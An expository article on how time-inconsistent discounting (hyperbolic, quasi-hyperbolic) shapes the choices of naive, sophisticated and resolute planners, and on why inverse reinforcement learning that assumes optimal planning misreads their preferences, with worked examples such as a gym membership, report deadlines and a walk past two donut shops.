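# Inferring the preferences of time-inconsistent agents from their choices

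## Discounting, reversed preferences and the problem of inference

An agent is time-inconsistent if it ranks the same dated outcomes differently as time passes, without having learned anything new. For example, someone may resolve to start saving next month, then make the same resolution again when next month comes. Their plans suggest one set of preferences and their actions another, so an observer who sees only the actions may infer the wrong set. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem, which arises from how people weigh rewards that arrive at different times.

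The standard example is a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models this choice with an agent that multiplies the value of anything t days away by 1/(1 + t). If each dollar is worth one unit to the agent on the day it arrives, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55. With both sums thirty days further off, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. The passage of time alone is enough to reverse this preference. Nine days before the $100 is due, each option is worth exactly 10, and after that the agent prefers the $100.

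Real people reverse their preferences in this way. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) gave 36 subjects a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, then shortened both delays. All but two switched to the smaller reward. Studies reviewed in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) found the same reversal in pigeons.

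### Three discount functions

Utility here means the number an agent attaches to an outcome at the moment of experiencing it, before any discounting for delay. (Machine-learning papers call it reward.) The discount function d(t) is the weight the agent gives now to utility that arrives after a delay t, with d(0) = 1. The agent values a stream of utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at u₀ + d(1)u₁ + d(2)u₂ + …

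Dollars are sometimes a poor stand-in for utility. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace this warning to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, regardless of how much they care about next year's pleasures. The $100 example works as an illustration because we assume that the agent enjoys the money on the day it comes.

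Three discount functions are the most common in the literature. Under exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t (economists write δ^t), so each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later; a larger k means a more impatient agent. The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed this form in the 1980s. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which are exponential except for an extra factor β on everything that is not immediate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced these weights in 1968 to describe how one generation values the next, and David Laibson and others later applied them to a single person. The further β is below 1, the stronger the agent's present bias. Ericson and Laibson report that typical estimates put β well below 1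 and δ close to 1.

| Delay in days | Exponential (γ = 0.95) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.333 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.091 | 0.633 |
| 30 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.518 |
| 31 | 0.204 | 0.031 | 0.513 |
| Day 1 weight ÷ day 0 weight | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Day 31 weight ÷ day 30 weight | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

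The $100 choice depends on the last two rows. An agent waits a day for $110 only if the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. The exponential agent in the table waits whether the $100 is immediate or a month off, and one with γ = 0.9 would wait in neither case. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents take the $100 when it is immediate but wait when it is a month off. A hyperbolic agent with k below 0.1 per day, however, has a shallow enough curve that it waits in both cases.

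Surveys also show that people discount less steeply over longer delays. Frederick and colleagues recount an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people what future sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. An exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay. There is a separate dispute about whether such rates measure only a taste for sooner pleasure, or also doubts about being paid and other reasons to prefer the present.

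### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. He found that, among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential guarantees this. His intuition was that someone who plans in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 must still give the two years the same relative importance in 1957 to stick to the plan.

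A short argument in discrete time, close to the one that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give in *Time Consistent Discounting*, shows why the ratios have to be constant. Take a reward x that arrives after t steps and a reward y that arrives after t + 1, and choose their sizes so that the agent is exactly indifferent:

x · d(t) = y · d(t + 1), so x/y = d(t + 1)/d(t).

After t steps, the first reward is immediate and the second is one step away. A consistent agent must still be indifferent, so x/y = d(1)/d(0) = d(1). Combining the two equations gives d(t + 1) = d(1) · d(t) for every t. Each step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by γ = d(1), so d(t) = γ^t. Conversely, an exponential discounter is always consistent. When s steps pass, its weights on all future dates grow by the same factor, γ^(−s), and multiplying every option's value by the same positive number cannot change which is largest.

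The result relies heavily on the assumption that the weights depend only on delay. Strotz gives the example of champagne on his birthday. If he gives that evening extra weight because of its date, the weight does not change as the day approaches, so his preferences do not reverse. Lattimore and Hutter let the discount weights vary with the agent's age and find that, in general, an agent is consistent exactly when its later weights on future dates are its original weights on those dates, all multiplied by a common constant. An agent that counts every reward equally up to some fixed date and ignores all later rewards meets this condition, though its discounting is not exponential.

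An agent that always looks two steps ahead can fail badly. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the reward grows each time the agent waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step the agent plans to collect the reward at the next step, so it never collects anything.

The same qualification limits what a reversal in the laboratory proves. Frederick and colleagues point out that subjects in these experiments answer both questions at about the same time. Concluding that someone who now prefers $110 in 31 days will change her mind on day 30 requires assuming that she will discount then as she does today. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested that assumption with real payments. He asked 117 students for the smallest payment they would accept a week later instead of $100 today, and the smallest they would accept in week five instead of $100 in week four. In week four, he offered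 them the second choice again.

Fifty-six of the 117 students, or 48 per cent, gave the same answer as before. Of the 61 who changed, 37 had become less patient, a majority too small to rule out chance. Reversals at the first sitting did not predict well who would change. Of the students who changed, 25 had shown no reversal, and 15 of the 56 who stayed consistent had shown one. The proportions might be different for food or cigarettes, since modest sums of money a week apart are only a mild temptation. Still, observing the same choice on two dates is a better way to find out whether someone is time-inconsistent than comparing two choices made on the same date.

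### From utilities to behaviour

Most choices of interest come in sequences, where one action determines which others become possible. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The $100 choice becomes a small Markov decision process if the agent is free to change its mind. On day 30 the agent is in a state where it can take $100 or wait, and waiting leads to a state where it receives $110. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

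An exponential discounter plans optimally by following the policy with the highest expected discounted utility. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus γ times the value of acting optimally from the next state, so the agent can find this policy by working backwards. This recursion holds because the agent's valuation today of what comes next differs from its valuation tomorrow only by the factor γ.

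The method fails with hyperbolic weights because the best policy depends on when it is judged. The policy that is best from day 0 waits on day 30, but by day 30 the best policy is to take the $100. Skalse and Abate (2025) conclude in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that "optimal" has no single meaning for such an agent. A modeller also has to specify how the agent deals with its own later choices, above all whether it is naive and overlooks its coming change of mind or sophisticated and plans around it. The agent's planner is the whole procedure, including biases, that turns its utilities into behaviour.

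People also make mistakes. Models commonly allow for this with softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(αV), where V is the action's value and α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect maximisation. The more value a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it. With α = 0.1, the hyperbolic agent that values an immediate $100 at 100 and the delayed $110 at 55 takes the $100 about 99 times in 100. When the same agent chooses a month ahead, it values the $110 at 3.44 and the $100 at 3.23, and picks the $110 only 50.5 per cent of the time. Discounting has shrunk the difference between the two values so much that the agent's choice can look random even though it prefers the $110.

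### From behaviour back to utilities

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this machinery in the other direction: it infers a reward function from observed behaviour by inverting a model of the planner. Behaviour is the joint product of utilities, beliefs, discounting and planning, and the observer sees only the behaviour. Evans and colleagues make the unknowns explicit. Their agent has beliefs about the world, a utility function U, a type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a discount parameter k and a softmax parameter α. Writing θ for the whole bundle, they apply Bayes' rule:

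P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ).

For each candidate agent, the observer runs the planner to compute the probability of the observed actions, then multiplies this by the prior probability of that agent.

Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be a steep exponential discounter, a hyperbolic discounter, a patient person who doubts that the $110 will arrive, or a patient person who chose by mistake. If she also picks $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, and each dollar gives her the same utility whenever it comes, exponential discounting alone no longer explains her choices. Distrust specifically of tomorrow's payment, or a mistake, would still explain them.

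Evans and colleagues give a reason not to treat every departure from the optimum as a random slip. Random slips average out over many observations, but a bias shifts choices in the same direction every time. For example, a person might smoke every day, wish to quit and regret each cigarette. An observer could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

The problem of inference dates back to the exponential discounting model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson's aim was to measure utility, and that the theory of choice over time was a by-product. Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money, earns interest at rate r, discounts future utility at rate π and spends the money over time to maximise total discounted utility. At the optimum, the marginal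 utility of spending at time t is proportional to e^((π − r)t). An observer who knows π and r can therefore infer the shape of the utility function from the person's spending.

Samuelson assumed that the way a person discounts is "known to us". If it is not, the same spending path can fit a low discount rate with one utility curve and a higher rate with another. He suggested finding the discount rate by varying the interest rate until spending stays level over time, at which point the interest rate r equals the discount rate π. But this relies on discounting being exponential, and Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities discounted in this way.

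Economists have studied time-inconsistent choice since Strotz's article in the 1950s, both to predict how people will save, borrow and respond to policy and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Strotz already worried about that judgement, because a person who disagrees with his earlier self has no single set of wishes to respect.

Machine-learning researchers took up the inference problem around 2015, with more immediate uses in mind. Evans and colleagues cite social networks as one application that depends on learning preferences from behaviour, since they use a person's past clicks to choose which posts to display. Most work in the field still assumes exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate cite only three earlier papers on inverse reinforcement learning that consider hyperbolic discounting. They also distinguish imitating a person from learning what the person prefers.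 Any reward function that reproduces the behaviour is good enough for imitation, but learning preferences requires the correct one, and a function that fits everything the smoker does may still misrepresent what the smoker prefers.

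## How naive, sophisticated and resolute planners behave

When an agent's preferences will change before it has carried out its plan, its behaviour depends on its discount function, what it expects its later selves to do, and whether it can hold them to the plan. For convenience, economists treat the agent in each period as a separate "self", which controls only that period's action and treats that period as the present.

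### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t) and is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a utility of −1. Exercising, one step later, has a utility of −16, and enjoying the benefits, a step after that, has a utility of 30. The agent can go home for a utility of 0, either instead of buying or instead of exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth

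−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is better.

A resolute agent judges everything by its preferences at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent makes the same plan and buys, but replans inside the gym and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, making the membership a waste worth −1, so it never buys. Without discounting, the outcomes total 13 for the resolute agent, −1 for the naive agent and 0 for the sophisticated one.

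Skalse and Abate's general definitions follow the same pattern. A resolute policy maximises expected discounted utility as calculated from the initial state. A naive policy takes, in each state, an action that begins the best plan from that state, whether or not the agent will follow it through. A sophisticated policy takes only actions that are best given that the same policy will choose all later actions.

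A resolute agent's action can depend on how long ago it made its plan, as well as on the state it is in. Suppose an agent in some state can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it is resolute and made its plan two steps earlier, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Naive and sophisticated agents restart the count of delays at every step, so they have the same preferences whenever they return to the same situation.

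### A recursion for naive and sophisticated agents

Evans and colleagues describe naive and sophisticated agents with a single formula. Let EU(s, a, d) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s, when the agent regards that action as lying d steps away. Then

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. The agent makes a softmax choice based on these values, and when it really acts, d is 0.

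The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent imagines making its next choice at delay d + 1, as if it would value the options then as it does now. The sophisticated agent imagines making that choice at delay 0, which is how it will actually choose.

In the gym problem, with k = 1 and no softmax noise, the naive agent at the entrance values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and going home at 0. It expects to exercise, so it values buying at −1 + 2 = 1. The sophisticated agent predicts that it will make the later choice at delay 0, where exercising is worth −1 and going home 0. It expects to go home, so it values buying at −1. A resolute agent would need a different rule for acting, choosing at delay t after t steps instead of resetting the delay to 0.

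The sophisticated agent uses delay 0 only to predict its future choice. It still weighs the consequences from the present, so it remains present-biased. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) illustrates this with a report that takes 1 unit of effort to write on Thursday or 1.5 on Friday. Suppose that immediate effort feels twice as large as later effort. On Thursday, writing now feels like 2 units and writing on Friday feels like 1.5, so naive and sophisticated agents both wait. The sophisticated agent knows that the work will feel like 3 units on Friday, but this does not change its preference on Thursday.

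### Where the types coincide, and where sophistication is ambiguous

Under exponential discounting, these distinctions disappear because the agent has no change of mind to foresee or resist. Skalse and Abate prove that the sets of resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are then all equal to the set of optimal policies.

In the gym problem, an exponential discounter never buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. It buys the membership only if −1 − 16γ + 30γ² is positive, which requires γ to be above about 0.59. Once inside, it exercises if −16 + 30γ is positive, which is true whenever γ is above about 0.53.

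The types behave the same under exponential discounting if agents always maximise. In the recursion of Evans and colleagues, softmax noise makes the types' behaviour differ slightly. The naive agent predicts its later choices using discounted values, which are closer together, so it expects to make more mistakes than it will.

When discounting is not exponential, an agent may have more than one "sophisticated" policy. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can either take 1/2 now and stop, or continue to a second choice, where it can take 1 at once or wait a step for 2. The later self is indifferent, because it values the delayed 2 at 2/2 = 1, but the earlier self prefers waiting, because it values the 1 at 1/2 and the 2 at 2/3. For the earlier self, continuing is therefore better than stopping if the later self will wait, and equally good if the later self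 will take the 1. Both ways of breaking the later self's tie give a sophisticated policy, but the value of continuing differs between them.

Mixing the two policies can produce an agent that is not sophisticated. Suppose that one policy continues and then waits, and the other stops at once but would take the 1 if it reached the second choice. An agent that follows each with probability one half at every choice values continuing at 7/12, which is more than the 1/2 it gets from stopping, yet it sometimes stops. Naive agents avoid this problem because they value each action by the best plan that could follow it, and that value does not depend on how a later self would break a tie.

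Modellers have to add a rule for choosing among equally good actions. Skalse and Abate have the agent pick each with equal probability, which gives a unique sophisticated policy whenever the problem must end within a fixed number of steps.

Problems without a last period can have several sophisticated policies, even if the agent is never indifferent between options. In the lecture notes *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) considers someone who would rather do a task tomorrow than today, but would rather do it today than in two days. One consistent policy is to act on odd days and wait on even days. On an even day she waits because she will act tomorrow, and on an odd day she acts because waiting would delay the task by two days. Acting on even days and waiting on odd days is also consistent. If there were a deadline, she could work backwards from the last day to find which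 policy applies.

### Deadlines and temptations

When a task has a deadline, the types can finish it weeks apart. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing is 3 on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. She has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so she halves every future cost and does not otherwise discount.

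An agent without present bias writes the report in week 1, when it costs least. The table shows how the two biased agents reason. Each predicts which week it would write in if it waited, then compares the cost of writing now with half the cost in that week.

| Week | Cost now | Naive agent's alternative | Sophisticated agent's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (week 2): waits | 2.5 (week 2): waits |
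| 2 | 5 | 4 (week 3): waits | 6.5 (week 4): writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4): waits | 6.5 (week 4): would wait |
| 4 | 13 | none: writes | none: would write |

The naive agent puts the report off three times, always expecting to write it the following week, and misses the best film. The sophisticated agent works backwards from the deadline. It predicts that it would put the report off in week 3, so waiting in week 2 would mean writing in week 4. To avoid that delay, it writes in week 2. It can safely wait in week 1 because it knows it will write the report a week later.

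A resolute agent with the same β would also write in week 2, since that is the best plan as judged in week 1. It keeps to its plan, but the plan reflects the present bias the agent had when making it.

Sophistication harms the agent when the rewards are immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin keep the same four films but give the person a coupon for one of them, so the values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now pleasures instead of costs. An agent without present bias waits for the last film, and so does a resolute one. The naive agent also plans to wait, but in week 3 it prefers 8 now to half of 13 and uses the coupon.

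The sophisticated agent sees the worst film. It knows that it would give in during week 3, so in week 2 it would choose 5 now over half of 8. In week 1 it therefore chooses 3 now over half of 5. It sees little point in waiting because it lacks the naive agent's false belief that it will hold out.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task must be done exactly once, a sophisticated agent never does it later than a naive one with the same preferences. The sophisticated agent is more pessimistic about what its later selves will do, so waiting looks less attractive. Acting earlier helps if the agent tends to procrastinate and usually hurts if it tends to act too soon.

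The pessimism can be strong enough to make a present-biased person act earlier than an unbiased one, so finishing early doesn't prove that someone is free of present bias. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The later rewards are 12, 18 and 18, and the immediate costs are 3, 8 and 13. An unbiased student writes on Saturday. On Friday, a sophisticated student with β = 1/2 would also like to write on Saturday, but she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. Writing on Friday is worth 12/2 − 3 = 3 to her and writing on Sunday is worth (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5, so she writes on Friday.

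The ordering can reverse if the agent has to act more than once. Suppose the immediate rewards in three periods are 6, 11 and 21, and an agent with β = 1/2 must collect two of them, at most one per period. The naive agent takes the first two. The sophisticated agent waits in period 1, because skipping the 6 forces its later selves to collect the 11 and the 21. It could not bind itself this way when it had only one reward to collect.

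### How much naivety can cost

These examples involve only a few periods. To find out how large the losses can get in general, *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, first published in 2014) represents a task as a graph. Each node is a stage of progress, and each edge is an action with a cost. The agent must find a path from the start to the goal and can never return to a node it has left. At each node, a naive agent picks the path with the lowest total cost, counting the next edge in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes one step along that path and then plans again.

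The starting point is a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had a package to send, and each day he put it off until the next. Suppose that sending it takes an effort of c, each day of delay carries a penalty of 1, and effort feels b = 1/β times as large when it is immediate. Waiting a day reduces the perceived effort by (b − 1)c, so he delays whenever this is more than 1, and he faces the same comparison every day.

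If the task also gets harder with time, the losses multiply. Suppose β = 1/2, finishing the task today takes 1 unit of effort, and each delay multiplies that effort by 1.9, while waiting itself takes none. Finishing tomorrow always seems to take 0.95 times as much effort as finishing now, so the naive agent waits. After ten delays, the task takes about 613 units of effort.

Kleinberg and Oren show that no graph can be much worse than this. An agent leaves the lowest-cost path only if the perceived cost of the alternative, which includes β times the cost that will then remain, is no more than the true cost of the lowest-cost path. One step can therefore multiply the lowest remaining cost by at most b. In a graph with n nodes, the agent's total cost is at most b^(n − 2) times the lowest possible cost, a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the task.

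Losses on that scale require a structure that Kleinberg and Oren call a fan. It is a row of nodes that each link to the next node and to a common goal, like the successive days on which Akerlof could have sent his package. They report a result by Tang and colleagues that if the agent's total cost is more than b^(k − 2) times the lowest possible cost, the graph must contain a fan with k nodes in its row. Finding the fan can involve merging neighbouring nodes and ignoring the direction of the edges. Large losses therefore come from repeated opportunities to put off finishing.

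These results assume that β stays the same. If it varies randomly from step to step, the worst case can be exponential or constant, depending on the distribution of β, according to *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020).

Sophistication removes the exponential losses. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph. The ranking reverses if the edges carry rewards instead of costs. A naive agent then always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may collect only an exponentially small share. O'Donoghue and Rabin had found the same reversal for activities that a person does once. Even a very slight present bias can cause large losses for naive people when costs are immediate, and for sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

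O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking the naive and sophisticated extremes literally. A naive person might eventually learn that she procrastinates, though people can know that they generally procrastinate and still be too optimistic about their current project. A sophisticated person might not give in at the first opportunity because she is somewhat unsure how she will behave later.

### Why fewer options can help

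Taking options away can make a present-biased agent better off, but never an agent with consistent preferences. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who has to complete two projects during a three-week course. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for finishing the course is 16, but she is naive with β = 1/2, so she values it at 8 until she receives it.

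In week 1 she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks, at a perceived cost of 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5. In week 2, keeping to this plan would cost 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both projects to the last week would cost 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she waits again. In week 3 she faces an immediate cost of 9 for a reward she values at 8, so she drops the course.

The teacher can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of week 2. The student then does the first project in week 2 because the perceived cost of 6 is less than the reward, which is worth 8. In week 3 the second project costs 4, and she finishes.

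Removing options does not always help, since a naive agent may need an option that it will never use. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of someone who takes up the violin in the hope of becoming a concert performer and later settles for playing at a modest level. She needed the grander prospect to start and the modest one to keep from giving up. Two groups of researchers proved that deciding whether any set of deletions will get a naive agent to its goal is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

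Kleinberg and colleagues construct tasks that a sophisticated agent will carry out for some reward but refuse for a larger one. The larger reward can make a later self willing to take a route that takes a lot of effort. The earlier self foresees this and decides not to begin.

### Partial naivety

Many people know they procrastinate but underestimate how much. A partially naive agent has a true present-bias factor β and believes its later selves will have a factor β̂ between β and 1. It is sophisticated if β̂ = β and fully naive if β̂ = 1. To predict its behaviour, one first works out what a sophisticated agent with factor β̂ would do in each later period. The partially naive agent expects its later selves to behave this way, but makes its own current choice with β.

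Sarver applies this method to the report with costs 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a true β of 1/2. If β̂ is 5/8 or more, the agent waits until week 4, like the fully naive agent. If β̂ is below 8/13, or about 0.615, it writes in week 2, like the sophisticated agent. Between 8/13 and 5/8, it writes in week 1 and does better than either, so a more accurate view of oneself does not always lead to a better outcome. An agent in this range believes that it would wait in week 2 and write in week 3, so it compares a cost of 3 now with half of 8.

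Sarver also shows that for any given task, a small enough error in β̂ makes no difference to behaviour. How small depends on the task, and any error, however small, leads to very large losses in some tasks. Suppose that β = 0.5, β̂ = 0.6 and the cost of finishing grows by a factor of 1.8 with each delay. The agent waits because 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 is less than 1. It expects its next self to finish the task because 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 is more than 1. The next self reasons the same way and also waits, and after ten delays the cost is about 357 times what it was at the start.

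When an agent is trying to keep costs down, overestimating its own bias is much safer than underestimating it. Kleinberg and colleagues find that an agent that expects to inflate immediate costs by a factor b′, when the true factor b is smaller, incurs at most b′ times the lowest possible cost. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one.

For a long time, economists mostly assumed full sophistication. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) attributes this partly to a belief that naive agents would behave in "crazy" ways. It replies that naive and sophisticated agents often behave identically, and that where naivety predicts very damaging behaviour, people do behave that way. For example, a person may announce hundreds of times that she will start a diet or stop smoking tomorrow. No exponential discounter or sophisticated agent would make that prediction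 and be wrong so often.

People also do things that a fully naive agent would have no reason to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of Christmas clubs, savings schemes that people join to restrict their own later choices. A fully naive agent would see no need for one because she expects to follow her present plan anyway. They conclude that people have elements of both sophistication and naivety, and their 2015 review reports growing evidence that models with at least some naivety explain behaviour better.

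## Why biased choices look irrational to an observer who assumes optimal planning

Naive and sophisticated agents both do things that no optimal planner would do. An observer who assumes optimal planning must explain this behaviour as a mistake or an unusual taste. Both explanations can be wrong, as the following walk shows. The example is adapted from Evans and colleagues, with distances and utilities chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

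### A walk past two donut shops

Three roads leave the agent's starting point. The first leads to a donut shop, D1, 2 steps away. The second is the direct road to a vegetarian cafe, which passes an identical donut shop, D2, after 3 steps and reaches the cafe after 5. The third is a detour that avoids both donut shops and reaches the cafe after 6 steps. A donut has a utility of 10 and a meal at the cafe has a utility of 24. The agent knows the map, eats only once and discounts utility t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic function with k = 1.

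At the start, the cafe is worth 24/6 = 4.0 by the direct road and 24/7 = 3.43 by the detour. A donut is worth 10/3 = 3.33 at D1 and 10/4 = 2.5 at D2. The naive agent therefore sets out for the cafe on the direct road. Its valuations change as it walks:

| Steps walked on the direct road | Donut at D2 | Meal at the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 (at D2's door) | 10.00 | 8.00 |

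The agent prefers the cafe until it is less than half a step from D2. At the door, it values the donut at 10 and the cafe at 8, so it goes in. It has walked 3 steps for a donut it could have had after 2.

The sophisticated agent has the same utilities and discount function, but it predicts that it would stop at D2. The direct road is therefore worth only 2.5 to it, and its best options are D1 at 3.33 and the detour at 3.43. It takes the detour and reaches the cafe one step later than necessary.

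### Why no optimal planner takes this walk

Suppose the observer assumes that the agent plans optimally and would rather have any given meal sooner. Such an agent never eats at D2, whatever its utilities for donuts and the cafe.

An optimal planner chooses its highest-ranked plan at the start and carries it out, because it learns nothing new along the way and its ranking of dated outcomes stays the same. Eating at D2 after 3 steps cannot be that plan, because eating at D1 after 2 steps provides the same donut sooner. With exponential discounting, γ²u > γ³u for any positive donut utility u and any γ between 0 and 1. This inequality doesn't depend on the cafe's utility, so a better cafe might lead the agent to skip D1, but it cannot make D2 the best place to stop.

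The same argument rules out the detour, since the direct road leads to the same meal a step earlier.

The proof depends on the assumption about delay, because an agent that did not mind waiting or walking would be indifferent between the two donut shops and might eat at either. O'Donoghue and Rabin construct choices that no time-consistent preferences can explain, whatever the person's attitude to delay. In one of them, a naive person with β = 1/2 must do a task in one of three periods. Doing it in period 1 costs nothing and brings a later reward of 1, doing it in period 2 costs 5 immediately and brings a later reward of 8, and doing it in period 3 costs 1 and brings no reward.

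The agent skips period 1, where acting is worth 0.5 to her, because she expects to act in period 2, which seems worth (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. When period 2 comes, acting is worth 8/2 − 5 = −1 and waiting is worth −0.5, so she waits again. She loses 1 and gets nothing in return, when she could have gained 1 without giving anything up by acting in period 1.

A sophisticated person can do something equally odd. Suppose that acting in period 1 brings no reward and a later loss of 1, acting in period 2 brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later loss of 8, and acting in period 3 brings a reward of 1 and no loss. With β = 1/2, she would like to wait for period 3 but knows that she would give in during period 2. To prevent this, she acts in period 1 and takes a loss of 1 with no reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that such cases exist for both types at every β between 0 and 1.

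### Reading the bias as noise

If the observer is sure that the donuts are identical and that the agent dislikes delay, the observer must treat the walk to D2 as a mistake. Softmax choice allows for mistakes, but an optimal planner with softmax noise is never more likely than not to take this walk.

Suppose that the agent likes donuts, discounts exponentially and makes softmax choices both at the start and at D2's door. The probability that it takes the direct road and then stops at D2 is below one half, whatever its utilities for the donut and the cafe and whatever the level of noise. If it values the donut at the door at least as much as walking on, then the direct road was worth less than D1 at the start, so it takes that road less than half the time. If it values walking on more, it stops at D2 less than half the time.

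With a softmax parameter α of 10, the naive agent takes the walk to D2 about 99.5 per cent of the time. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 95 per cent, but below 1 in 1,000 under the observer's model.

Treating the walk as noise also makes the observer's other predictions worse. An observer who explains the walk with a low α will expect the agent to be careless everywhere. Suppose the agent can choose between an immediate donut and an immediate cafe meal. The naive agent with α = 10 is practically certain to take the meal, because its utility is 24 against the donut's 10 and no delay distorts the comparison. An observer who has settled on α = 0.1 gives the donut a 20 per cent chance, even with the correct utilities. Evans and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted a model without time inconsistency to three walks. Under that model, the walk that didn't fit counted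 as noise, and predictions of future choices became very uncertain.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, similarly points out that when a smoker wishes to quit, the smoking gives no reason to expect erratic behaviour in the rest of the person's life. Random error may be a better model of throwing a ball, where misses scatter around the target.

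### Reading the bias as taste

If the observer instead allows any utilities, including different ones for D1 and D2, the walk looks perfectly rational, but the inferred preferences are wrong.

Suppose an observer assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. An optimal agent goes to D2 instead of D1 only if the donut at D2 is worth at least 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as much as the one at D1. It stops at D2 instead of walking on only if the cafe is worth at most 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 times as much as the D2 donut. The observer concludes that D2 makes better donuts than D1 and that the cafe is at best slightly better than D2. In fact the donuts are identical, and the agent gets 2.4 times as much utility from the cafe as from a donut.

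The sophisticated agent's detour leads the observer to a different mistake. With γ = 0.9 and a cafe utility of 24, arriving a step late reduces the value at the start by 24 × (0.9⁵ − 0.9⁶) ≈ 1.4. For the detour to be optimal, the observer must assume that the agent gets at least that much value from the longer walk. Similarly, the naive agent buys a gym membership with a utility of −1 and then goes home without using it, so the observer must assume that the agent gets at least 1 unit of pleasure from owning the membership.

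These explanations are somewhat plausible. When Evans and colleagues asked people about similar walks, some suggested that the agent liked the second donut shop better or wanted a long walk. But an observer who places no restrictions on the agent's tastes can find a utility function that fits any choices, so a good fit is not evidence that the agent has those tastes.

The wrongly inferred tastes lead to wrong predictions when the options change. If the cafe closes, someone who really prefers D2's donuts still walks to D2. The naive agent goes to D1, because 3.33 is more than 2.5 and there is no cafe to draw it onto the direct road. If D2 closes instead, someone who loves walking still takes the detour, but the sophisticated agent takes the direct road. In both cases the biased agent changes its choice when an option it was not going to take is removed. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people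 with time-consistent preferences never do this.

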